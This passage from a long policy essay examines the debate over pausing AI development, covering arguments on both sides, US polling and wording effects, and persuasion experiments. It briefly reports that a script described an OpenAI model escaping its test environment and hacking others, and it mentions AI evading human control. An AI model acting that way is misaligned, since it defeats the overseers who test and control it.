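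Another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that supporters of a moratorium bear the burden of proof because governments do not pause most new technologies. This custom supports the argument only if the reason for it applies to AI. Societies let people sell new furniture and software without permission because they can usually fix whatever goes wrong, but they require advance approval for drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors. Custom cannot settle which group AI belongs in, because that depends on how bad and how reversible its failures would be.

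Distrust of state power is a stronger reason to oppose a pause. A temporary measure can become permanent, as when Germany took its oldest reactors offline for three months in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and never restarted them. Opponents of a pause can be free of status quo bias and still fear it in others, because a temporary pause would become the new status quo and people would grow attached to it. The same reasoning gives pause advocates a reason to act early. Once millions of people rely on an AI system, withdrawing it will feel like a loss, and status quo bias will favor the present trend.

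Many opponents also cite earlier false alarms. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says in its subheading that doomsayers "have a long track record of being wrong". It cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963, speaking of nuclear war, gave odds of about three to one against the human race surviving the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s. Ehrlich's mistake is evidence that experts can exaggerate disasters. Russell's is weaker evidence, because any extinction alarm that people can look back on must have been false, since nobody would have survived a true one.

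People who rely on this record should also apply it to hopeful forecasts. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which would also be unprecedented. Someone who dismisses a 10% risk of extinction as speculation but counts the patients who would die because of a pause is applying two standards of evidence. If neither forecast deserves any weight, the cases for hurrying and for stopping both lose most of their force.

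### Which arguments pass

A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and many people who use a bad argument also have a good one. The results below assume that the person making the argument believes its factual claims.

| Argument | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop, because the risk of killing everyone is around 10%. | Passes. The answer stays the same whoever acts and whichever way the default runs. |
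| AI has advanced far enough and should stay where it is. | Fails, unless there are signs that the danger begins near the present level. |
| Wait, because nobody knows what would happen. | Fails alone. Passes if people would learn something useful by waiting and could still build later. |
| Companies may not endanger people who have not agreed. | Passes if the person applies the same rule to other imposed risks. |
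| Deaths from disease and old age are normal, so a delay does no real damage. | Fails, because the same deaths from a new disease would seem like an emergency. |
| Go faster, because the benefits are large and the risk is low. | Passes. |
| Oppose any change to the current pace, because technology follows its own course. | Fails, because people set the pace, and a natural danger would still be worth stopping. |
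| Delaying AI is murder. | Fails, unless refusing to regulate a deadly AI is murder too. |
| Governments would run a pause badly or never end it. | Passes as an objection to a government pause, but gives no reason to want AI sooner. |
| Earlier predictions of doom were wrong. | Passes only if the person is equally skeptical of predicted cures. |

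## How question wording changes poll results on slowing AI

The tests for bias compare a person's answers to different versions of one choice. Polls allow a cruder comparison across the whole public, because pollsters have worded questions about slowing AI in many ways since the open letter of March 2023. Most polls have found majorities for slowing it, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the other answers offered.

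### Where opinion stood in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

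CBS News had published a similar finding in *Will AI harm humans?* on September 18, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. It found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Opinion had looked much the same before the September dispute. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). At the end of May, YouGov (2026), an online polling company, found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also thought AI was advancing too quickly.

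Only 19% of respondents in Pew's survey and 27% in AP-NORC's approved of the present pace of AI progress, so most people do not seem to have a status quo bias in favor of that pace. They could still be attached to the present state of the world, which slower progress would preserve for longer.

Pollsters have asked about bans less often. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that does research and polling on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When asked whether companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. The same voters answered very differently when they had to choose between a ban and something else.

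### YouGov's test of 2023

The only clean test of how wording affects support for a pause is more than three years old. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% were in favor. Mentioning only the pause's supporters might have inflated that figure, so YouGov ran a second poll that split respondents into three groups.

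| What the group read before the question | Support for a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| The case for a pause, as in the first poll | 61% |
| The case for a pause and a short case against it | 60% |

YouGov reasonably concluded that wording had little effect, but the test could have missed a moderate one. If the second poll had about 333 respondents in each group (1,000 in total, a common size for a national survey), the 95% confidence interval for the effect of reading the case for a pause would run from −4 to +10 percentage points. The arguments were also only a sentence or two long. Researchers have since run experiments with fuller arguments, which test something different.

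Wording can't explain the gap between the two polls, because the second group read the same text as everyone in the first poll, but its support was eight points lower. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since all three groups were at least eight points below 69%. The remaining explanations are differences in who answered, when they answered and what else YouGov asked them. News of the letter was fresher during the first poll. People may also be readier to support a pause after answering questions about human extinction than after answering questions about the economy. Nobody has separated these possibilities, but their combined effect was larger than that of any change YouGov made deliberately.

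The think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own poll later that April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They had made the question more neutral by writing that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had given the number, and by adding that other technology leaders disagreed.

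Elsey and Moss suggest that their neutral wording may explain the lower support. But YouGov's third group also read both sides, and 60% of them supported a pause. The Rethink Priorities poll also differed in how it found respondents. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and then adjusted the results to match the population. In that poll, 24% of respondents took no side, compared with 19% of YouGov's third group. Among people who did take a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 74% in YouGov's, so the larger share who took no side explains only a small part of the gap.

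Two other polls from that year show how much results can differ even when the wording is almost the same. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favor. When Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April, 70% were in favor. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, and the two pollsters used different methods. So a ten-point gap between two pollsters' results is poor evidence that a difference in wording caused it.

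### Judging the pace and backing a policy

Saying that AI is developing too fast doesn't commit a person to any particular remedy. One person may say it because they want a law, another because they want companies to be more careful, and a third with no remedy in mind.

There is no matched pair of figures for this choice of wording. The share who call the pace too fast is often close to the share who support a pause. In Pew's survey, 63% said the pace was too fast, and in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% wanted an immediate pause. These may not be the same people, because if 63% of adults hold one view and 64% hold another, as few as 27% could hold both.

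Groups can also rank differently on the two kinds of question. In AP-NORC's survey, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, according to Fortune. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether voters were more excited or more concerned about AI, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Young people may be less frightened of AI in general and still want it to arrive more slowly, perhaps because they have their careers ahead of them. Or the surveys may have reached different young people, since AP-NORC draws its sample at random and the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join.

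Support for AI oversight varies with the exact version a poll describes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. The least popular version, in which the government tests the strongest models for national-security risks, had 59% support. In the most popular, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. All eight versions had majority support, so the finding that the public prefers some oversight is fairly secure. The 19-point range comes partly from wording and partly from differences between the policies.

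### "Slow", "pause" and "ban"

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% of respondents to its 2025 survey supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute organized the pause letter, so it has an interest in high numbers, but that doesn't explain the nine-point gap between its own figures. These figures are the closest thing to a matched comparison of "slow" and "pause", but only the first description includes "heavily regulated", and respondents could support both policies even though the two can't be in effect at the same time.

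The AI Policy Institute's survey has better pairs of questions. Some questions asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Others asked them to choose between this ban and mandatory safety standards. The institute did the same for a ban on local data centers, where the wording of the ban was identical both times.

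| Ban | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

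If the same voters answered both questions about powerful AI, at least 42% of them (63 minus 21) preferred a ban to no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The two questions offered different options, so this is not a framing effect. The answers are also consistent, because a voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would support a ban only when the alternative is no regulation.

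The institute also described the options unevenly. Voters who considered mandatory standards read that the standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and would keep AI from evading human control. Voters who considered the option of no regulation read only that users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. Because the description of the standards listed their benefits, the standards might have won by less with a plainer one. The data-center guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, so some of the 19 points that the ban lost may have come from voters who care about jobs rather than dangerous AI.

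The word "ban" may matter less than people in this dispute assume. The AI Policy Institute calls its option an "outright ban" in its charts, but the option is a temporary halt that ends when research shows the systems are safe, which most people would call a pause. In the summer of 2025, Verasight, another polling company, asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor and 16% were opposed. The institute's ban had similar results when the alternative was no regulation, with 63% in favor and 17% opposed. Neither question offered moderate rules as an option.

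The ending condition also seems to make little difference to support, although it should make a large one. A six-month pause is short, a pause until Congress passes stronger regulations might last a few years, and a pause until someone proves superintelligence safe might never end, if Häggström is right that companies cannot supply such proof. Support for all three was between 58% and 69%. The first and last of these polls were about three years apart, so rising worry about AI could have hidden an effect. But many respondents are probably reacting to the general idea of caution rather than to the terms.

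The 82% who agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it were supporting a conditional ban. They were offered no alternative, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them. People in the AI policy debate often cite figures like this as support for prohibition, but the 21% figure from the same survey is a better guide to how many voters would choose a ban first.

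### Naming supporters and opponents

YouGov's second poll asked a matched pair of questions. Support was 58% without information about the letter's signers and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Elsey and Moss changed "more than 1,000" leaders to "some," but they changed other things too, so the effect of this change can't be isolated. Verasight attributed the idea to "some experts" and had no comparison group.

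All of these questions referred to technology leaders or experts, whom few respondents in 2023 would have associated with a party. Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause that year, although Democrats were more likely to want a federal regulator. Naming a politician in the question might change answers much more, and indirect evidence suggests it would. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly around June 1, 2026. In AP-NORC's survey in late September, two weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap had grown from 5 points to 22.

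Two pollsters with different methods produced those figures, so part of the change may not be real. If the change is real, many Republicans changed their minds, or at least their answers, even though the question stayed the same. In that case, a poll that asked whether people agreed with Amodei or with Trump would mostly measure their party affiliation.

### Naming a cost

No matched pair of questions tests a specific harm from slowing AI, such as delayed cures or a Chinese lead. The closest test is YouGov's third group, which read a short case against the pause, and support fell by one point. But that case was only a brief statement that some people disagree, which is much weaker than a claim that patients will die waiting for cures.

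Some pollsters do mention a downside of slowing AI, but a mild one. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, respondents chose between companies getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, and companies advancing rapidly at the risk of mistakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% chose to go slowly. Hardly anyone would mind a downside described only as "slower progress." If the question had said that slower progress meant new cancer drugs arriving a year late, the 77% might well have been lower.

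The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with what it considered the strongest objection to them. It also asked a simple question about one policy, which allows a rough comparison. When asked only about a formal government review before companies release a model, 65% of voters supported it and 19% opposed it. When asked to choose between such a review, modeled on the approval of new drugs, and a lighter approach, 68% preferred the review and 20% the lighter approach. Including the objection did not visibly reduce support for the review, although the comparison with drugs may have increased it.

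AP-NORC's questions about priorities give some idea of which drawbacks would matter to people. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China important, so an argument about losing to China would probably move them more. But people rated each priority separately and could call all of them very important, so the ratings don't show how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for more human control of AI.

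### A worldwide or an American pause

Polls don't cover parts of the argument over rivals, because no pollster has asked the same people matched questions about a pause by every country and a pause by the United States alone. Any difference in their answers would not be a framing effect, because the two pauses are different policies.

In an informal Prolific survey of 1,484 Americans, more people disagreed than agreed with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research", which is unusual among polls on this subject. The statement gave no time limit for the pause and covered all AI research. In optional comments, a substantial number wrote that they would support a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up. Others doubted that countries would keep an agreement. When a poll doesn't specify who would pause, people who say no may be rejecting an American-only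 pause, while people who say yes may be picturing a worldwide one.

The evidence on international cooperation is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, international scientific organizations were among the bodies that Americans most wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, ahead of the companies that build it. But when the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with other countries on standards, only 55% were in favor and 26% opposed, a weaker result than on any of its eight questions about federal oversight. Many people may find impartial scientists in charge more appealing than negotiations with foreign governments, even though a worldwide pause would require those negotiations.

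### Middle options and "not sure"

Offering a middle or "not sure" option mostly changes how large the minority looks. Pew let people say they weren't sure about the pace of AI, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three published answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
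| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The share who think AI is moving too fast is almost the same in both surveys. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow", which suggests that people often give these answers when they have no opinion. But the surveys were seven months apart, so opinion may have changed in between. Small differences also appear without any clear cause. In a YouGov survey on May 9 to 11, 71% said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, on a similar question, no party's figure was above 71% and independents were at 59%, so the total must have been several points lower.

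Two polls on AI regulation differ in much the same way. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, yes or no. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania let people say that the government had done too little, about the right amount or too much. In the first poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little, compared with 68% in the second. But only 13% in the first poll thought it was doing enough or more than enough, compared with 30% in the second. Someone who thinks there are too many rules has no natural answer to Quinnipiac's question, and 13% gave no answer.

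Offering only two choices can turn a moderate majority into a large one. If the 27% in AP-NORC's survey who called the pace about right had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been about 78% for slower and 22% for faster. That nearly matches the 77% and 23% in the Axios Harris poll, which offered no middle answer. The match may be a coincidence, since Harris asked a different question a year earlier, but it shows that the two results could be consistent.

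Such questions are most useful when repeated unchanged. Quinnipiac also asked its question in April 2025, when 69% thought the government was not doing enough. The rise to 74% is small, but a change in wording didn't cause it.

### What pollsters call AI

How a poll describes AI may matter as much as how it describes the policy. Monmouth told respondents that AI meant "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase and estimated that 48% leaned toward more good than harm. Elsey and Moss suspect that Monmouth's description made people imagine a hostile machine. The different answer scales probably contributed too. Rethink Priorities let people say that AI would do slightly more good than harm, while Monmouth's respondents with mild views may have said that the two would be equal.

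Answers about AI's danger also depend on the time limit in the question. In 2023 YouGov set no deadline and found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents about two periods, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, while 22% thought so within 50. A pollster could therefore make the public look frightened or calm by choosing the deadline. This matters for polls on slowing AI because people who expected extinction from AI were more likely to support a pause.

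### From "slower" to a particular law

A poll respondent's answer that AI is moving too fast does not show which models they think a pause should cover, who should enforce it, when it should end or whether it should depend on other countries. Legislators who write a pause bill have to decide all of these. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, sets exact limits on training runs and unmonitored chips.

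People who want AI slowed may not trust those who would carry out a slowdown either. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that in Pew's 2026 study, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Since 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 30% of adults held that view and also doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. In September, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, Labow reports. Fox News found in December 2025 that voters who wanted to go slowly were divided over whether Congress or the industry should be in charge, with women and younger voters tending to choose the industry. Those who chose the industry are closer to Sacks than to Amodei on who should be in charge, though they agree with Amodei about speed.

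People also want AI to slow down for different reasons, and a given law would satisfy only some of these people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, worries most about self-driving trucks taking his job. A cap on training frontier models could pass without keeping those trucks off the road. A voter who objects to data centers near her home might welcome a cap that stops new construction but lose interest if companies could keep building data centers to run existing models.

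Some of these opinions may also be weak. In 2023 Elsey and Moss found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject can record "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot. Such answers are less likely now. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI. In Verasight's survey, 36% strongly favored a temporary pause and only about 5% strongly opposed one, so most people with strong views favored slowing down.

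The polls are stronger evidence against acceleration than for any one way of slowing down. In the 2026 surveys, between 1% and 8% of Americans thought AI was moving too slowly, whatever the wording, and only 8% of likely voters chose no regulation over mandatory standards. Which alternative to the present rules the public prefers depends on the options Congress offers. If a temporary ban were the only bill available, its sponsors could truthfully cite 63% to 17% in favor. If a bill for mandatory standards were also available, opponents of the ban could cite 66% to 21% against it from the same survey.

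## Whether arguments about acting or delaying change public opinion

In 2023, YouGov gave people a sentence or two for and against an AI pause, and their answers hardly changed. Other researchers have tried stronger material, including political speeches, sets of headlines and a live talk. None of them appears to have compared support for a pause between people told that building AI is a risky act and people told that delay causes deaths. The closest experiments suggest that a single argument about AI usually shifts opinion by a few percentage points, and there is little evidence on how long the shift lasts.

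People may change their answer after reading something because of its wording or because they learned something from it. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked some people whether AI requires careful management, others whether robots do, and others whether both do. The answers were practically the same, so wording had no visible effect in that survey. Someone who supports a pause after hearing for the first time that an AI model broke out of its testing environment has a reason to change their answer. Either effect can wear off within days. A lasting change of mind is one that people still report weeks later without rereading the argument.

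### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a direct contest between opposing arguments took place in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reactions. One script argued for safety rules. An opposing "techno-optimistic" script promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims.

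That result favors the safety side, but it is weak evidence. Engagious, a research firm, gives no figures and names no client. It also wrote both scripts, and a committed accelerationist might have written a better case for acceleration. In the safety script, Engagious argued for testing, incident reports and an off switch rather than a pause.

A proper test would randomly divide people into at least four groups. The first would read an unrelated article, the second the argument that companies are endangering everyone, the third the argument that delay lets patients die, and the fourth both arguments in random order. Everyone would then answer the same question about a proposed pause.

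Even this would not show whether the language of acting and delaying matters, because the two arguments contain different facts. To test that, two more groups would have to read identical facts, such as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and six million deaths from a year's delay. One group would also read that companies are imposing that 10% risk on the public and that a pause means stepping back. The other would read that a pause means blocking cures and that building means letting scientists carry on. A difference in opinion between these two groups would be a framing effect.

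To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap when support is near 50%, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 9,400 for all six. To keep that many for a second survey a month later, they would need to start with about 14,500, assuming 65% return. Economists and political scientists have already run a survey on AI that was nearly as large.

### Speeches about jobs and headlines about extinction

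Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report an October and November 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They registered their plan in advance and randomly gave each person one of three invented political statements or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

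Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and reading a balanced one raised it by 4.0. Reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, which still left a majority in favor of intervention.

The effect of the balanced statement is almost exactly the sum of the other two effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the two arguments partly cancel out and the warning is stronger. The statements also moved people toward the middle. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised worries about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic.

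The experiment still bears only indirectly on the dispute over a pause. Its statements were about work, not extinction or cures, and "intervene" can mean promoting AI as well as restraining it. For example, people who read the optimistic statement were 3.3 points more likely to favor tax credits for innovation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on messages about extinction, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In 2024 the two political scientists recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and showed each person either nothing or five news headlines with short summaries about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits.

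Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

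These results weaken the distraction argument, but they concern beliefs about danger rather than support for a pause. Someone can come to think AI is more dangerous and still oppose a pause, for example because they expect other countries to keep developing it.

### Messages about medicine and about China

The best evidence on medical benefits comes from the corporate consultancy Teneo. Its *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes a randomized test of common pro-AI arguments on 2,004 British adults. Only the argument that AI could improve public services, with shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, changed opinion measurably, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. More dramatic visions of how AI might transform society had less effect.

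If Teneo split its sample evenly among six groups, for example, chance alone could produce gaps of seven or eight points between any two of them. The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, but the survey could have missed shifts of four or five points caused by the other arguments.

Participants in the Engagious groups also doubted large promises about health. Together, the two results suggest that people respond to medical benefits they can picture and distrust sweeping forecasts like Amodei's. But hospitals could shorten waiting lists with the AI they already have, so the argument that persuades people to like AI gives them little reason to oppose a pause on frontier models.

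The randomized evidence on competition with China is old. Zhang and Dafoe told everyone in their 2018 survey that an arms race in AI was beginning, then gave some people one of three short articles. The first urged the United States to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

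Only the article quoting Musk had a statistically significant effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, but did not significantly change support for cooperating with China. The size of the reduction is unclear because the summary describes it as slight, while the main text gives it as 27%. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles on two questions, making six comparisons. Even if no article had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result, assuming the comparisons were independent and used the usual threshold.

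The appeal to stay ahead of China therefore failed in 2018, but the rivalry is much more prominent now. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, most of whom chose rules over keeping the American lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested descriptions of AI regulations with varying features on people in seven countries, who on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Both studies measured preferences among options that researchers laid out, so a forceful speech about China might still change some answers. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

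### Studies without a control group

The only study that asked people about a pause before and after they saw a message is from April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and asked them whether AI laboratories should pause for six months. It then showed each of them a news article or video about the danger and asked again. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a Time article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown.

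Support for a pause by the laboratories rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Among people who wanted the laboratories to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 70% to 80%.

That ten-point rise is less impressive than it seems. If the subgroup was the same people both times, it had about 72 members, so the rise means that about seven of them changed their answer. If the researchers regrouped people after the message, the subgroup had grown to about 117, and the two percentages describe partly different people.

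The larger problem is that everyone in the study received a message. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may change their answer because they have had time to think or have guessed what the researcher hopes to see. Suppose another 300 people had watched a cooking video between the two questions and their support for a pause had risen from 24% to 32%. The news items would then account for only 7 of the 15 points. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the rise the message caused.

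*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has the same problem. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceeded unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

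People who knew a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and 93% already called the risk a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk had not convinced them, the average rise overstates the talk's effect.

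In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander assigned readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the danger of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo. The blog's readers were far from typical, though, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate.

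### Effect sizes and funders

The table gives one main result from each study, but some studies found larger changes on other questions. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, for example, the pessimistic statement raised the share of people who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points. After the Harvard talk, the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Some rows use percentage points and others use points on a scale, so only some are directly comparable.

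| Study | Who ran it or paid for it | Compared with | Main result | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Province of Bolzano; the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary | People who read nothing | 6.7 points more wanted intervention | Argument and new claims, then persistence |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Researchers at the University of Zurich | People who read nothing | 0.28 on a five-point scale | New information |
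| Teneo | The consultancy itself | A control group | 11 points more supported AI | Argument and new claims |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund; Good Ventures | People who read no article | Less support for military AI, size unclear | Argument, plus a separate test of wording |
| Existential Risk Observatory | The organization itself | The same people earlier | 15 points more wanted laboratories to pause | New information mixed with the effect of asking twice |
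| Kestin and Soares | The speaker and the moderator | The same people earlier | 6 points on the average risk estimate | Argument mixed with the effect of asking twice |
| Slate Star Codex | The blog's author, who wrote one of the essays | Readers of a placebo essay | 0.5 on a ten-point scale | Argument, then persistence |

Of the table's results that are shares of people, the largest comes from a study without a control group and the second largest from a firm that sells advice on persuasion. In the controlled experiment by Battiston and colleagues, no statement changed support for intervention by more than 6.7 points. With so few studies, this pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to expect a well-run test of the two arguments about a pause to find a gap of a few points rather than twenty.

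### From opinion to action

Campaigners also want to know which arguments lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked last. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and other organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation. Their method ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message may not change anyone's mind.

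Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to the most effective topic, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The lab had sought $52,750 in donations for experiments of this kind, according to its *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

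Neither experiment tested the effect of describing AI development as a dangerous act, because the researchers varied which harm people read about, not whether the message described somebody as causing it. The post reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British experiment. People usually get angry at somebody, so a message about companies gambling with other people's lives might prompt more action than one that only says humanity could die out.

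In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one on the petition website. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered the share of people willing to sign any petition by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. An argument can therefore change what people want from politicians without making them more willing to petition for it.

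### Whether the change lasts

Only two of the studies in the table surveyed people again later, and their results conflict. Alexander questioned his readers again after a month and found that about two-thirds of the original effect remained. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the second, and those who returned may have been more interested than those who did not.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With about 750 people in each group, chance could produce gaps of up to five points. The follow-up would therefore probably have detected the original 9.3-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if it had fully persisted, but could easily have missed a gap a third that size.

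The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Alexander's readers had read a long essay on a subject many of them already followed, while Battiston and colleagues gave participants a three-paragraph statement from an imaginary politician. They suggest that the effects of such political messages fade faster than those of information. They also point out that Trump was elected and the German government collapsed between their two surveys.

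An experiment on a different question supports the idea that facts can change people's views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Weeks later, working under an algorithm had made little difference to the workers' views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information shifted those views significantly.

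Engagious saw something similar when it changed its safety script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, which most participants had not heard about. Both groups then found catastrophic risks more plausible. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script, and it did not check whether participants still held these views a month later.

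## How company and government leaders have framed slowing down, 2023 to 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that humanity had probably been bound to build it since the invention of the transistor. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace".

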